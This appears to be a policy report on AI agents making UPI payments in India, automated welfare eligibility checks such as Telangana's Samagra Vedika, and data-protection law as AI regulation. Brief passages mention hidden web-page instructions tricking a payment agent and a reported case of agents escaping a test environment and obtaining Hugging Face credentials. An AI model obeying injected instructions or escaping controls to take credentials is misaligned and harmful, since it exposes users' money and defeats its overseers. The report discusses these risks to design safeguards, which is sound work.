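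Each time the lender asks for data, the aggregator compares the request with that record. A request fails if it comes after the end date, or if it is a third fetch when she agreed to two. Her bank separately checks the request, then encrypts the statements so that only the lender can open them. If she withdraws her permission, later requests fail. The aggregator's log shows who asked for what and when.

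The software's protection ends when the lender opens the file. The tailor's permission may require the lender to delete the file after 30 days, but neither the aggregator nor her bank can delete it from the lender's computers. Somebody has to enforce the deletion under RBI's rules or India's data-protection act. The software also can't detect whether she had much choice about giving permission, since refusing usually means no loan.

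### Why this needs fewer inspectors

Checking one in a thousand of each day's UPI payments would take about 2,200 inspectors, if each spent one minute per payment and worked six hours a day. The switch and the banks check every payment. A payment with the wrong PIN doesn't go through, so the chance of a fine, which is so important for ordinary rules, hardly matters here.

Inspectors still have to check that the software follows the rules, but they can concentrate on several hundred banks and their apps instead of millions of shops. RBI also gives banks a reason to check themselves. If a customer loses money in a payment that broke the authentication rules, the bank that holds the account must repay the full loss.

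A shared system also weakens a foreign company's threat to leave. When Meta warned that it might close Facebook in Nigeria, users had nowhere to take their customers and contacts. If Google withdrew its payment app from India, users would keep their bank accounts and could install a rival app that reaches the same shops. NPCI could also disconnect an app that broke the rules without going through a foreign court. This leverage over foreign companies may be the most useful feature for other countries, and it comes from letting every app connect to every bank, not from any particular technology.

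### Letting software pay

UPI's designers assumed that a person with a phone would start each payment, but an AI agent that buys groceries needs permission to pay while its owner is doing something else. RBI's September 2025 list of exemptions from two-factor authentication doesn't mention AI agents, so companies have mostly relied on approval the owner gives beforehand.

| Arrangement | What the owner approves beforehand | Spending limit | Latest known stage |
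|---|---|---|---|
| UPI Circle, extended to software | A link between the account and a device or program | ₹5,000 a payment, ₹15,000 a month | Authorised in October 2025, for a small group of users at first |
| Reserve Pay | A blocked sum for purchases from a merchant | About $105 for up to 90 days | Pilot with an AI assistant, February 2026 |
| Pine Labs' P3P | A mandate for later purchases | Set by the mandate | Live on one gold-buying platform, June 2026 |
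| Unified Agentic Protocol | Spending rules for a registered agent | Not settled | On hold, September 2026 |

UPI Circle originally let an account holder share limited spending power with someone such as a child or an elderly parent. Khaitan & Co's *Enabling Agentic Payments on UPI Rails* (2025) explains how NPCI extended it to devices and software. An agent can pay only merchants in India, and can spend no more than ₹5,000 in total during the first 24 hours. The account holder must approve the link with two proofs of identity, and the bank must check the identity of both the device and the user before every payment. One person can link up to five devices or programs. Together they could spend up to ₹75,000 (about $790) a month, which is a lot of money for most Indian households.

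Business Today (2026) reports that the payment company Razorpay and NPCI used Reserve Pay in a pilot inside Claude, the AI assistant of the American company Anthropic. Once users had approved a limit for each merchant, they could order from the delivery services Zomato, Swiggy and Zepto without entering a PIN again. P3P goes a little further, since its first use lets an agent buy digital gold when the price reaches a target (*Pine Labs Launches AI Agentic Payment Protocol for Frictionless UPI Transactions*, 2026).

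NPCI meant the Unified Agentic Protocol to replace this patchwork with a national standard. A Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *India Preparing Framework to Let AI Agents Make Small UPI Payments* (2026), gave the second week of September as the expected launch date. Apetrei (2026), in *India prepares agentic payments rollout on UPI network*, says the protocol would build on UPI Circle and Reserve Pay and probably start with frequent, low-cost purchases such as groceries. The evening before the launch, NPCI told the industry it would not go ahead. Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026) cites five people who said the protocol still needed RBI's clearance. NPCI planned to spend a few months on user protection and on who would be liable when an agent goes wrong, then reapply.

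The delay looks sensible, because caps on each user do little about a fault that many users share. If a million people use the same shopping agent and an update makes it waste ₹500 of each person's money, they lose ₹500 million (over $5 million) even though every payment is within its limit. NPCI could reduce this risk with a second cap on the total that all copies of one agent may spend in an hour. That would need a register of which agents run on the same software.

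Nor does UPI check what an agent does before it pays. Mohanty (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, quotes an industry leader who describes the danger as the chance of an error multiplied by the number of steps. The exact formula, if errors are independent, is

chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*

Here *e* is the chance of an error at each step and *n* is the number of steps. An agent that errs on 1 percent of steps has an 18 percent chance of at least one error over 20 steps. It may catch some of its own errors, and many will be harmless. But UPI checks only the payment, so if the agent misreads the shopping list at step 3 and pays at step 20, UPI will not detect the mistake.

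### Who bears the loss

In June, RBI (2026) revised its rules on fraud losses for seven types of bank, with effect from January 2027. The rules were not written with AI agents in mind. Fox Mandal's *RBI Revises Customer Protection Framework for Fraudulent Transactions* (2026) summarises the version for commercial banks. Under that version, customers lose nothing if the bank was negligent, or if the fault lies elsewhere in the system and they report the fraud within five days. If customers' own negligence caused the loss, they bear losses until they report the fraud, and the bank bears any later losses.

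The version for small regional banks, RBI's *Local Area Banks – Responsible Business Conduct Third Amendment Directions* (2026), puts the burden of proof on the bank. Customers can also recover part of some small losses even if they were careless. A careless customer who loses ₹20,000 and reports it in time gets back ₹17,000, of which RBI pays ₹13,000 and the sending and receiving banks pay ₹2,000 each. Each person can claim only once, and the scheme covers only frauds in the first year.

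These rules fit AI agents badly. If an agent buys 50 kilos of rice when its owner wanted five, that is hardly fraud, because nobody has stolen anything and the owner approved the spending limit. The owner has to argue with the shop or the agent's developer. The case is harder if hidden instructions on a web page trick the agent into paying a dishonest merchant. The bank might blame the developer, in which case the owner would get the money back, or it might blame the owner, because the rules treat giving payment credentials to another person as negligence. An owner who had linked the agent through UPI Circle would have a better defence, because UPI Circle doesn't require handing over a PIN.

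The vendor can blame the way the customer used the agent, and the company that offered it can blame the vendor. Governance Now's *Agentic AI* (2026), reporting on a November conference in New Delhi, notes that both may be right while the customer has still lost money. Until someone settles who is liable, the simplest arrangement would require the company that registers an agent to repay the user first and then recover the money from whoever was at fault. Banks already do something similar for payments that break the authentication rules.

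### Credentials for agents

A payment system that admits agents must be able to check whom an agent works for and what it may do. Verifiable credentials are one way to prove this. A credential is a digital statement that its issuer has signed with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed it and that nobody has altered it since.

Suppose the tailor's bank issues a credential that lets a particular agent spend ₹2,000 a week at grocery shops until 31 December. The agent shows the credential to a shop's system and uses its own secret key to prove that it is the agent named in it. The system checks the bank's signature, the end date and a list of withdrawn credentials, then records the purchase. The shop doesn't have to phone the bank or know the tailor, but it does need a trustworthy list of issuers, which someone has to keep up to date.

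A credential proves that an agent has permission, but not that it understood its instructions, so an agent tricked by a web page will still present a valid one. Attackers can also steal the secret key. Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (September 2026) described agents that broke out of a test environment and obtained credentials linked to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Low caps and short expiry periods limit the damage in both cases.

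Governments will need something similar for their own websites. The World Bank expects AI agents to search registers, check eligibility and possibly apply for benefits on citizens' behalf, whether or not governments prepare for them. Its *World Development Report 2026* includes a test of public services in 166 countries. Researchers asked four leading language models the kinds of questions citizens ask about 20 services, from taxation to public safety. They also sent automated agents to navigate government portals.

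The models gave better answers about countries that score well on the United Nations' index of digital government. The index predicted the agents' success much less well, and the World Bank attributes this to how engineers had built each portal. A government with modest digital services can therefore make its portal usable for agents fairly cheaply, by providing stable links, clear steps and text that software can read instead of scanned images. Countries where English is the main official language scored 0.2 to 0.4 points higher on the questions, after allowing for income and other measures of readiness. The bank suspects that this gap comes more from the models' training data than from the services themselves.

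The test measured whether agents could get around a portal, not whether the portal could tell an honest agent from a dishonest one. The World Bank advises governments not to block legitimate AI tools by accident. That is good advice for pages that only give information, but where someone can change the bank account that receives a pension, an agency should probably keep agents out until it can check their credentials.

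### Payments that pass every check

Fraudsters now mostly persuade people to pass UPI's checks rather than trying to break them. For example, a caller claiming to be a police officer might frighten someone into sending money. The payment goes through because the victim uses their own phone and the correct PIN. Regulators call this authorised push payment fraud. RBI's new liability rules cover a customer who pays under coercion, but it is less clear that they cover one who willingly sends money to a fake investment scheme.

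Fraud figures vary greatly by source. In an April 2026 discussion paper, RBI reported that people had complained to the national cybercrime portal about 2.8 million digital payment frauds in 2025, worth ₹229 billion (about $2.4 billion), up from 260,000 worth ₹5.5 billion in 2021. The total value hardly rose between 2024 and 2025, although the number of complaints grew by a sixth.

UPI accounts for a small part of that value. BOOM's *UPI Fraud Cases and Losses Rise Over Five Years* gives the finance ministry's count of 1.06 million UPI frauds, worth about ₹8 billion, between April and November 2025. That is roughly one reported fraud for every 150,000 payments, which is a good record, though many victims never report. Banks changed what they report in July 2024, according to Kashmir Life's *Digital Payment Frauds Touch Rs 4,457 Cr In 11 Years, Govt Says*. Their returns show only 5,997 digital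 payment frauds in the whole financial year that began in April 2025, down from 293,239 two years before, so a regulator who looked only at those returns would wrongly conclude that fraud had almost disappeared.

Rediff's *RBI Suggests Lagged Credit and 'Kill Switch' to Fight Payment Fraud* (2026) describes an RBI discussion paper that suggests delaying transfers above ₹10,000 by one hour, which would give victims time to change their minds. The paper also suggests that a trusted person approve some large payments. The average reported UPI fraud is about ₹7,600, so the delay would miss many frauds but cover the biggest losses. It also wouldn't apply to an AI agent that makes payments of ₹5,000 each.

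### Outages, and one powerful operator

A failure in a shared payment system cuts off everyone who depends on it. UPI failed for several hours on 12 April 2025. NPCI found that some banks' systems had flooded it with repeated status checks on old payments, and it later limited how often an app may check a customer's balance. AI agents could make this problem worse, because an agent waiting for a payment to clear can keep checking every second. A country that copies UPI should keep cash and some other payment method working.

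NPCI also has a lot of power. It runs the switch, writes the technical rules, decides which apps may join and is designing the standard for agents. Banks own it, so their interests may influence which newcomers it admits. RBI can check that power, as the delay to the agent protocol shows, but this depends on a central bank having enough engineers to question NPCI's work.

Even where software could enforce a rule, NPCI may not want it to. In 2020 it announced that no app should handle more than 30 percent of UPI payments. PhonePe, the largest app, handled nearly half in late 2024, when NPCI extended the deadline for existing apps to the end of 2026. The switch could reject payments above the limit, but that would leave millions of customers unable to pay.

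### Rules that software cannot check

If the lender's model turns the tailor down because of her sex or her neighbourhood, none of the systems she used will stop it. Aadhaar confirmed her identity and the aggregator confirmed her consent, but fairness depends on how the lender treats thousands of applicants, which no single message shows. Someone has to collect the decisions, compare groups and judge whether any differences are justified.

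A regulator can sometimes turn part of a judgement into a rule that software can check. Whether a lender asks for too much data is a matter of opinion, but a regulator could bar lenders from requesting more than six months of statements for a loan under ₹20,000, and an aggregator could enforce that limit automatically. The limit will be wrong for some borrowers, such as a seasonal farmer who may need a full year of records to show a decent income.

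### India's guidelines and the argument over binding rules

India has left most of these judgements to existing authorities. The technology ministry dropped its 2024 requirement for approval of new AI tools, and in November 2025 it published the India AI Governance Guidelines, which rely on existing laws and sector regulators instead of a general AI law. Business Standard describes the guidelines as based on principles and risk. They stress innovation, accountability, safety and inclusion. The government has also set up an IndiaAI Safety Institute to work on testing and standards.

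Mohanty, the lead writer of the guidelines, called several questions about agents unresolved in March 2026. They include who is liable, how people can intervene usefully as agents become more autonomous, what an agent may access, and what happens when it works across borders. He recommends that AI developers and large deployers make voluntary commitments and that independent bodies verify them. He also wants systems that record what agents do from the start.

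The escapes from test environments intensified the debate over regulating AI. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of AiEnsured, told Business Standard that high-risk and frontier AI needs "an independent regulator with actual teeth", able to demand tests, order repairs and delay a release. He specialises in testing AI, so mandatory tests would benefit his business. Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs TalentiFi-X, counters that India mostly deploys foreign models and that a blanket law would burden its start-ups. He would keep rules for models voluntary but set binding rules for those who deploy them in hiring, credit, insurance and public services.

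Mangalwedhe has the better case for now. India can make a lender or a hospital comply much more easily than it can delay a release in California, and today's systems can already cause the harms he lists. The two also agree that risky uses need binding rules and that India should be able to test AI independently. UPI offers some support for binding rules on deployers, since its authentication rules are compulsory and hundreds of millions of people still use it.

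### What a country needs before it copies India

Before India put an AI agent on UPI, most adults already had an identity number, a bank account and a phone. A 2007 law had given RBI power over payment systems, and the banks could afford to repay customers. India also had engineers who could write a common standard and test whether each bank followed it. This approach needs fewer inspectors, but it has to be run by a small team of very good specialists, whose mistakes affect the whole country.

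India's size also keeps the cost per payment low. If a switch and its staff cost $20 million a year, each payment costs less than a hundredth of a cent at India's volume, but two cents in a country that makes a billion payments a year, which is a lot on a one-dollar purchase. Smaller countries could share a switch with their neighbours or, as Rwanda did, start from open-source software.

Lower-income governments still seldom use DPI in their AI projects, so most are not close to deploying an agent that checks eligibility and pays benefits by itself. They could begin with a payment system that caps amounts, lets people cancel a mandate and keeps logs, which is useful with or without AI. Kenya's central bank got some of the same protection in 2007 from a transaction limit, a trust account and monthly returns. A ministry should correct out-of-date registers before connecting them, because otherwise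 the shared system will spread errors, such as a wrong birth date, to every agency that uses it.

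## When automated checks cut off people who are entitled

A benefits office makes an exclusion error when it refuses or removes someone who is entitled, and an inclusion error when it pays someone who isn't. Governments usually buy automated checks to find inclusion errors, which cost the treasury money. The checks also create exclusion errors, and whether these outnumber the correct removals depends heavily on how many recipients were ineligible to begin with.

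### Why an accurate check can be wrong about most of the people it removes

Suppose a programme pays 1 million people, of whom 2 percent, or 20,000, are ineligible. An automated check catches 90 percent of the ineligible people and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. If the programme removes everyone flagged, it removes 18,000 ineligible people and 49,000 entitled ones, so nearly three in four removals are wrong. The vendor can still truthfully claim about 95 percent accuracy, although a check that flagged nobody would be about 98 percent accurate.

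The general formula is

share of removals that are wrong = (1 − *b*) × *f* / [(1 − *b*) × *f* + *b* × *s*]

Here *b* is the share of recipients who are ineligible (the base rate), *f* is the share of entitled people the check flags, and *s* is the share of ineligible people it flags.

The share of recipients who are ineligible may be much higher than 2 percent. India gives free grain to about 800 million people, most of whom get 5 kilograms a month. Nagaland Post's *Survey finds ineligible beneficiaries in PMGKAY* (2026) reports that an evaluation for the food ministry judged 13.2 percent of 51,303 recipient households ineligible. In West Bengal, the share was 39.5 percent. The table applies the same check to 1 million recipients at each rate.

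| Share ineligible | Rightly removed | Wrongly removed | Share of removals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18,000 | 49,000 | 73% |
| 13.2% | 118,800 | 43,400 | 27% |
| 39.5% | 355,500 | 30,250 | 8% |

The evaluation covered households that already receive grain, so its inclusion-error figures can't show how many families have wrongly lost their cards. States also set their own eligibility rules. Tamil Nadu, where the evaluation put inclusion error at 38.7 percent, has long offered subsidised rice to nearly everyone, so part of its figure may reflect policy rather than mistakes.

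The central government is now preparing to remove ineligible cards nationwide, according to the Telugu-language news outlet Andhrajyothy (2026). If the method it chooses wrongly flagged 5 percent of entitled people, about 35 million could lose their grain.

### Telangana's merged records

Officials in Telangana, a southern Indian state with more than 30 million residents, used to decide who qualified for a food card by visiting homes and checking papers. In 2016 the state introduced Samagra Vedika, software that searches as many as 30 government databases, works out which records belong to the same person and merges them into a profile. Families that own a car or have a member in a regular job don't qualify for a card. Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024), an investigation first published by Al Jazeera, reports that the software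 tags a family as ineligible if it finds a close enough match with a disqualifying record.

Matching is difficult because the databases record names and addresses in different ways. Loosening a strict rule so that it catches the car owner who spells his name two ways also makes it more likely to treat different people as the same person. Even a very precise rule makes many mistakes when it compares each family with a whole register. If it wrongly matches a family with a car only once in 100 million comparisons, and the register lists two million cars, each family still has about a 2 percent chance of being matched with a stranger's car.

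More criteria mean more chances of a mistake. The News Minute's *Should be cautious SC pulls Telangana over 19 lakh cancelled ration cards* reports that the state considered 17 parameters when it cancelled cards. If each parameter wrongly disqualified only 0.3 percent of entitled families, and the mistakes were independent, together they would disqualify about 5 percent, the rate assumed in the example above.

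### One widow's appeal

Someone who has wrongly lost a benefit needs to be told why, and then needs somewhere to complain, evidence, a correct decision and back payment. Nearly every one of these steps went wrong for Bismillah Bee, a widow in Hyderabad who peels garlic for a living.

Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million food cards between 2014 and 2019 without notice, according to the Pulitzer Center. Bee lost hers in 2016. Officials left her renewal application undecided for four years, then rejected it in 2021 because her husband supposedly owned a car. He was a rickshaw puller named Syed Ali, and the software had wrongly matched him to a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali.

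Complaining was hard because local staff couldn't explain the decision. S. Q. Masood, an activist who helps excluded families, told the investigators that people used to get answers from local officials, but "now the officials just don't know".

Bee then had to prove that her family did not own a car. With help from Masood's organisation, she found the car's registration number and its real owner. The state already had the vehicle register and could have done this far more easily.

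When she presented the evidence, officials admitted the mistake but rejected her again, saying her family earned too much. The investigators found that this was also untrue. Formally, officials made every decision and could overrule Samagra Vedika, but they had to give reasons and evidence to do so. Overworked officials will usually avoid that paperwork by accepting the system's result.

In January 2024 Bee was still waiting for a card. She and her husband had been entitled to buy up to 12 kilograms of rice a month at ₹1 a kilogram instead of about ₹40, a difference of about ₹39,000 ($470) over seven years. The family missed meals while her husband was dying of cancer, and even full back payment would not make up for that.

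### Where staff shortages stop appeals

Few wrongly removed people get as far as Bee did. Suppose that, of the 49,000 people wrongly removed in the first example, 70 percent learn why their payment stopped, half of those complain, 60 percent of those who complain can find evidence, and 80 percent of those with evidence win. The office then restores payments to about 8,200 people. A minister who counted successful appeals would conclude that the check was wrong in 12 percent of removals, when the true figure is 73 percent.

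The appeals office would still struggle. About 17,000 entitled people would complain, and perhaps 3,000 ineligible people. Some cases need a home visit, so if an officer can settle four a day, 20 officers would take about a year to settle them all. A government that bought the software to save on staff may not have 20 officers to spare.

Rushing the decisions makes them less reliable, and asking applicants for more documents only moves the work to people less able to do it. The state can usually look up a vehicle or tax record in minutes, whereas a labourer may lose a day's wages each time she visits an office.

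### The court orders a recount

Masood challenged Telangana's cancellations in the state's High Court, which dismissed his case because the pandemic lockdown had ended. Two judges of the Supreme Court of India then ordered the state, in *S Q Masood vs State Of Telangana* (2022), to verify in the field all of the about 1.9 million cards it had cancelled under a 2016 central government directive. They also told the state's top civil servant to explain what field checks, if any, the state had made before cancelling the cards.

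By July 2022 the state had received 491,899 applications for verification and processed 205,734. It approved 15,471, or 7.5 percent. The Pulitzer Center infers that at least 7.5 percent of the cards were wrongly rejected, but that figure covers only the processed applications. Nobody knows the rate among the about 1.4 million cards for which no one had applied. Some of those families may have been ineligible or moved away, and others may never have heard of the recount. Officials may also have rejected applicants who were entitled, as they did with Bee.

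The state had said that it linked a house or vehicle to the wrong person in under 5 percent of cases and had corrected most of them. That figure and the 7.5 percent measure different things, so they don't directly contradict each other. The software also wasn't responsible for every wrongful cancellation, since the count of 1.86 million begins two years before the software was introduced. The recount does show that at least 15,000 households wrongly lost their cards.

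Winning in court did not bring food quickly either. In November 2023 the High Court found that Maher Bee, another Hyderabad woman whom the software had listed as owning a car, would be eligible for a ration card when the state next issued them. The state invited applications two months later and used Samagra Vedika again, according to South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards that deleted* (2024).

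Outsiders have had little chance to test Samagra Vedika. The state refused the Pulitzer Center's requests for its source code, and Amnesty International could not get the access it needed for an audit (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, 2026). In August 2026 the state's chief minister launched new smart ration cards with scannable codes for 10.5 million families (Hindustan Times, *Telangana CM Reddy launches smart ration cards for 10.5 million families*, 2026). It is unclear whether Samagra Vedika still screens applicants.

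A mistake in one register can also make someone lose a benefit that depends on another. In the northern state of Haryana, The Reporters' Collective, a group of Indian journalists, found that a family database wrongly listed thousands of people as dead, and they lost their pensions. *Bihar SIR Judgment Clarifies That Electoral Roll Exclusion Won't Result In Loss* (Jain, 2026) reports that lawyers told the Supreme Court in August that people struck off the voter rolls in West Bengal were also losing their rations. The court replied that removal from the rolls does not by itself end other benefits, but someone has to make sure the ration software follows that rule.

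### Fingerprints at Jharkhand's ration shops

Biometric checks are narrower than Samagra Vedika, testing only whether the person at the counter is the one on the card. In Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India, ration shop dealers were selling some of the subsidised grain on the open market, so the state began requiring customers to confirm their identity through Aadhaar, usually with a fingerprint.

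*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) reports an experiment that randomised which of 132 subdistricts, with about 15 million recipients in total, introduced the checks first. The checks alone did not measurably reduce leakage, the gap between the grain the state supplies and the grain recipients get. They made collecting rations slightly more costly for the average recipient. The 23 percent of households that had not already linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card received about 10 percent less.

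Leakage stayed the same because a fingerprint shows who came to the shop but not how much rice the dealer handed over. The state also kept sending dealers as much grain as before, whatever their machines recorded.

In 2017 the state began to reconcile stocks by subtracting from each dealer's next delivery any grain that, according to the records, should still have been in the shop. Suppose a dealer receives 2,500 kilograms a month for 500 people, hands out 2,000 and sells 500 on the side. After ten months, the records show 5,000 kilograms in stock, so the state sends nothing for two months. But the dealer has already sold that grain, so the customers go hungry.

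Reconciliation substantially reduced leakage, but between a fifth and a third of the cut in supplies came out of what recipients had been getting. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate recipients lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms. The state suspended reconciliation after a few months of complaints.

The evidence about the checks alone is stronger, because the state introduced them in a random order. Reconciliation started across the state at once, so its estimated effect depends on comparing results before and after. The economist Jean Drèze and his co-authors object, in Ideas for India's *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, that public summaries of the study gave the impression that an experiment had shown biometric checks reduced leakage. They are right that the experiment did not show this. Still, leakage is likely to fall when the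 state stops replacing grain that dealers have sold, so the before-and-after result is believable.

The state could have avoided some of the harm to customers by starting every dealer's account at zero on an announced date. Dealers would still have had a reason to stop stealing, and customers would not have borne the losses from the previous year's thefts.

### Why smartcards did better in Andhra Pradesh

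The same three economists had found much better results from biometrics in Andhra Pradesh, which then included Telangana. Their earlier experiment, published as *Building State Capacity* (2016), covered 157 subdistricts with 19 million people. The state introduced biometric smartcards for pensions and public-works wages in these subdistricts in random order.

Two years later, only about half of payments in the subdistricts that went first used the new system, but workers there were getting their wages sooner and more predictably. They were earning about 24 percent more from the scheme although the government was spending no more, so less money was being lost before it reached workers. The researchers found no sign that the cards had kept people out of the scheme.

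The cards came with a new way of delivering money. Workers had usually collected their wages at a post office, often outside their village. Banks then hired local people to pay them in the village and earned a commission on the payments, so the banks gained when people got their money. In Jharkhand, by contrast, the dealer who had been stealing grain also operated the fingerprint machine, and until reconciliation began, he had more grain to sell each time a customer failed the check.

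Andhra Pradesh also kept paying people who had no card or whose fingerprints did not match. Leakage still fell, even though these exceptions could have made fraud easier. Jharkhand required people to have a linked Aadhaar number to get grain at many shops, and much of the harm fell on families without one.

### Guessing who is poor from phone records

Fingerprints and smartcards don't show who is entitled to benefits. Where registers are unreliable, some governments have tried to estimate poverty from mobile-phone records. Researchers survey a few thousand households, train software to recognise how poor people's calls and top-ups differ from other people's, and use it to predict who else is poor.

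The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* includes a case from Bangladesh in which phone data was a bad guide to who was poor. This might happen because families share phones, a woman may use a SIM card in her husband's name, and the poorest people may have no phone at all. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) compared methods in Bangladesh and found that a conventional household survey was more accurate, but that phone data could be more cost-effective for a national programme that has to screen very many households.

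That may justify using phone data to hand out emergency cash quickly when the alternative is to give nothing for months, but it is a bad reason to stop an existing benefit. If a programme has a fixed number of places, every place that goes to a richer family by mistake also excludes a poorer one. A prediction is also very hard to appeal. Bismillah Bee could at least find the car's real owner, but no document can show that someone's calling patterns match those of poor people.

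### Whether the savings reach anyone

Jayesh Ranjan, who headed Telangana's information technology department, defended Samagra Vedika by telling the Pulitzer Center's investigators that the in-person checks it replaced had depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption. This is a serious argument, because officials who decide who gets a food card can sell that decision, and money lost to fraud can't be spent on food for other people.

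But savings figures can be misleading. If the programme in the first example pays $10 a month, removing 67,000 people saves $8 million a year, but $5.9 million of that is money the ministry owed to entitled people it removed. Posidex, the company behind Samagra Vedika, advertises savings of a few hundred crore rupees a year (one crore is 10 million). Neither Posidex nor the state has published the data needed to separate real savings from wrongful removals.

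Even real savings help other poor people only if the government spends the money on them. In Andhra Pradesh the money went to workers as higher pay, while in Jharkhand the state supplied less grain. Telangana's removals did not end corruption in the ration system. Maher Bee told the investigators that she now pays ₹10 a kilogram instead of ₹3 for the same subsidised rice, which she buys from dealers who siphon it off.

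David Nolan, a researcher at Amnesty International, adds that governments that have paid for fraud-detection software need to show results, which tempts them to accept more wrongful removals to catch more fraud. Officials can resist this by starting with cases that are easy to confirm. Hindustan Times' *PDS checks* (2026) reports that the central government flagged 262,000 of its own employees as possibly receiving subsidised grain they weren't entitled to. The government can check these cases against its own payroll, and a salaried employee can usually manage without the grain while it does.

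The case for automation is therefore strongest where many recipients are ineligible, the software flags facts that officials can verify, and the savings go to poor families who were left out. It is weak for a programme like the first example, even if the minister's motives are honest.

### Safeguards that follow from the evidence

Payments should continue during review. If the ministry keeps paying all 67,000 flagged people for the three months it takes to check them, $540,000 will go to ineligible people, or about $11 for each entitled person protected. At West Bengal's rate of ineligibility, the cost would be about $350 for each entitled person. A shorter review might make sense there, but stopping payments before the review would still take food from 30,000 entitled people in every million.

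The state should also bear the burden of proof. Before removing a family for owning a car, an official should confirm the match with something other than a name, such as an address or a home visit. The notice should identify the car so that the family can spot a mistake. If inspectors had to visit all 67,000 people and each made eight visits a day, 40 inspectors would need about ten months. A ministry with fewer inspectors can check fewer people and keep paying the rest. Because the ministry would pay for its software's false alarms, it would have a reason to demand better software.

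People whom the software can't recognise need a manual route. Andhra Pradesh's results suggest that a programme can keep one and still reduce theft. Dealers may abuse it, so staff should log each manual payment and look into shops that make unusually many. But a shop with an unreliable internet connection will have many failed scans for innocent reasons.

Finally, someone has to count the wrongful removals, and appeals undercount them because most people never appeal. Inspectors could visit a random sample of the people the software flags. A sample of 400 would take 50 inspector-days at eight visits a day, and would give an estimate, within about five percentage points, of the share of flagged people who are entitled. If the ministry does this before removing anyone, it can find out that three in four flags are wrong while families are still being paid.

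## Data-protection law as the first regulator of AI

A ministry that uses software to remove people from its rolls has little reason to count its own mistakes, so an outside body needs the power to make it do so. In many developing countries, only the data protection authority has that power. The World Bank found a data-protection law in almost all of the 121 economies in one of its databases. It counted only six economies outside the EU with a law covering AI in general. Adams and colleagues found independent oversight bodies for AI in just 28 of 135 countries.

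Data-protection law applies to AI systems that assess people because those systems use information about them. The law covers personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person, whether a person or software processes it. Most of the duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. A processor, which handles data on the controller's behalf, has fewer duties. The deployer of an AI system is usually the controller and the vendor is often a processor, so the duties fall mainly on an organisation with an office in the country.

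Of the 121 economies, 43 also require organisations to tell people when software has made a decision about them. In the other 78, someone refused a loan by an algorithm may never find out that an algorithm was involved, and so would not know to complain about it.

### From registration to an order to stop

Under Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019, a bank in Nairobi that wants to let software decide on small loans must first register and describe the data it holds and why it holds them. A clerk can check the form against a list. The regulator learns from registration where to look, but learns almost nothing about whether the software works. Brazil and India don't require ordinary companies to register.

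Next, the bank needs a lawful basis, which is one of a fixed set of legal reasons for using personal data. This might be the customer's consent, a contract with the customer or a legal obligation. Checking it takes a lawyer who can read the bank's contracts and argue with its lawyers, sometimes for months.

If the system poses a high risk to people, the bank must also write an impact assessment that describes the risks and how it will reduce them. Kenya's act requires the bank to submit the assessment 60 days before it starts processing data. A proper review needs a lawyer and someone who understands the software. If each pair of reviewers takes two weeks per assessment, the pace assumed for Bangladesh, an office with four reviewers can finish about 50 a year.

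The right to challenge automated decisions demands much less of the regulator, because the deployer handles each challenge first and the regulator hears only from people who are still unhappy afterwards. The Kenyan bank must tell customers in writing when software alone has made a decision that significantly affects them, and they can ask the bank to reconsider. If the software refuses 1,500 people a day and 5 percent of them ask, the bank has 75 cases to reconsider. At 20 minutes each, those cases take 25 hours, a day's work for about four employees.

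This right covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which leaves a large gap. A bank can have an employee click "confirm" on every refusal and argue that a person decided. The EU's highest court narrowed the gap in Europe in 2023, when it held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. That ruling doesn't bind Kenyan judges, but they cited two of the European court's other decisions in the Worldcoin case described below.

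If someone steals the loan files, the bank has 72 hours to notify the regulator. The regulator's staff must then read the notice, judge how serious the theft is and make sure the bank warns its customers. The 72-hour rule covers only security breaches, in which data are leaked, lost or altered. If a faulty update makes the software refuse loans to 10,000 creditworthy customers, the bank does not have to report it under this rule.

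Finally, the regulator can order the bank to stop using the data. Such an order takes less routine work than the other tools but needs better lawyers, because the bank will probably challenge it in court.

A small authority can therefore handle registration and complaints with clerks and a few lawyers. It will run short of staff first for reviewing assessments. Apart from an argument over lawful basis, that review is the only one of these tools that makes anyone examine a system before it has hurt somebody.

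### Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and India

All four countries have a general data-protection law, but the laws treat automated decisions quite differently. The table follows the text of each act.

| | Kenya (2019) | Nigeria (2023) | Brazil (2018) | India (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions by software alone | Right to refuse them, with exceptions; written notice and reconsideration | Right to refuse them, with exceptions; a person must step in on request | Review and an explanation on request | No specific right; data used for decisions must be accurate |
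| Who appoints the regulator's leaders | President, with parliament's approval; one six-year term | President, on a minister's recommendation; four years, renewable once | President, with the Senate's approval; fixed terms | Central government; two years, renewable |
| Exemptions for the state | National security or public interest | Many duties lifted for crime, security and health emergencies | Public security, defence and criminal investigation | Government can exempt whole agencies |
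| Highest fine | 5 million shillings (about $38,000) or 1% of turnover, whichever is lower | 10 million naira or 2% of revenue, whichever is higher | 2% of Brazilian revenue, up to 50 million reais (about $9 million) | ₹2.5 billion (about $26 million) |

Nigeria's law probably has the strongest wording. *Operationalizing Comprehensive Data Governance in Africa* (Okolo, 2024) lists the right to object to automated decisions among the main protections of the 2023 act, along with limits on sending data abroad. But as in Kenya, the right does not apply where the person consented or where a contract requires the decision, and a lender can usually claim one or the other. Nigeria's commission is independent under the act, but a minister recommends its head, who may want a second term. The commission supplements its staff by licensing private firms to check controllers' compliance. It dropped its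 case against Meta, but it does fine other companies. In July 2025, it fined the broadcaster MultiChoice 766 million naira (roughly $500,000).

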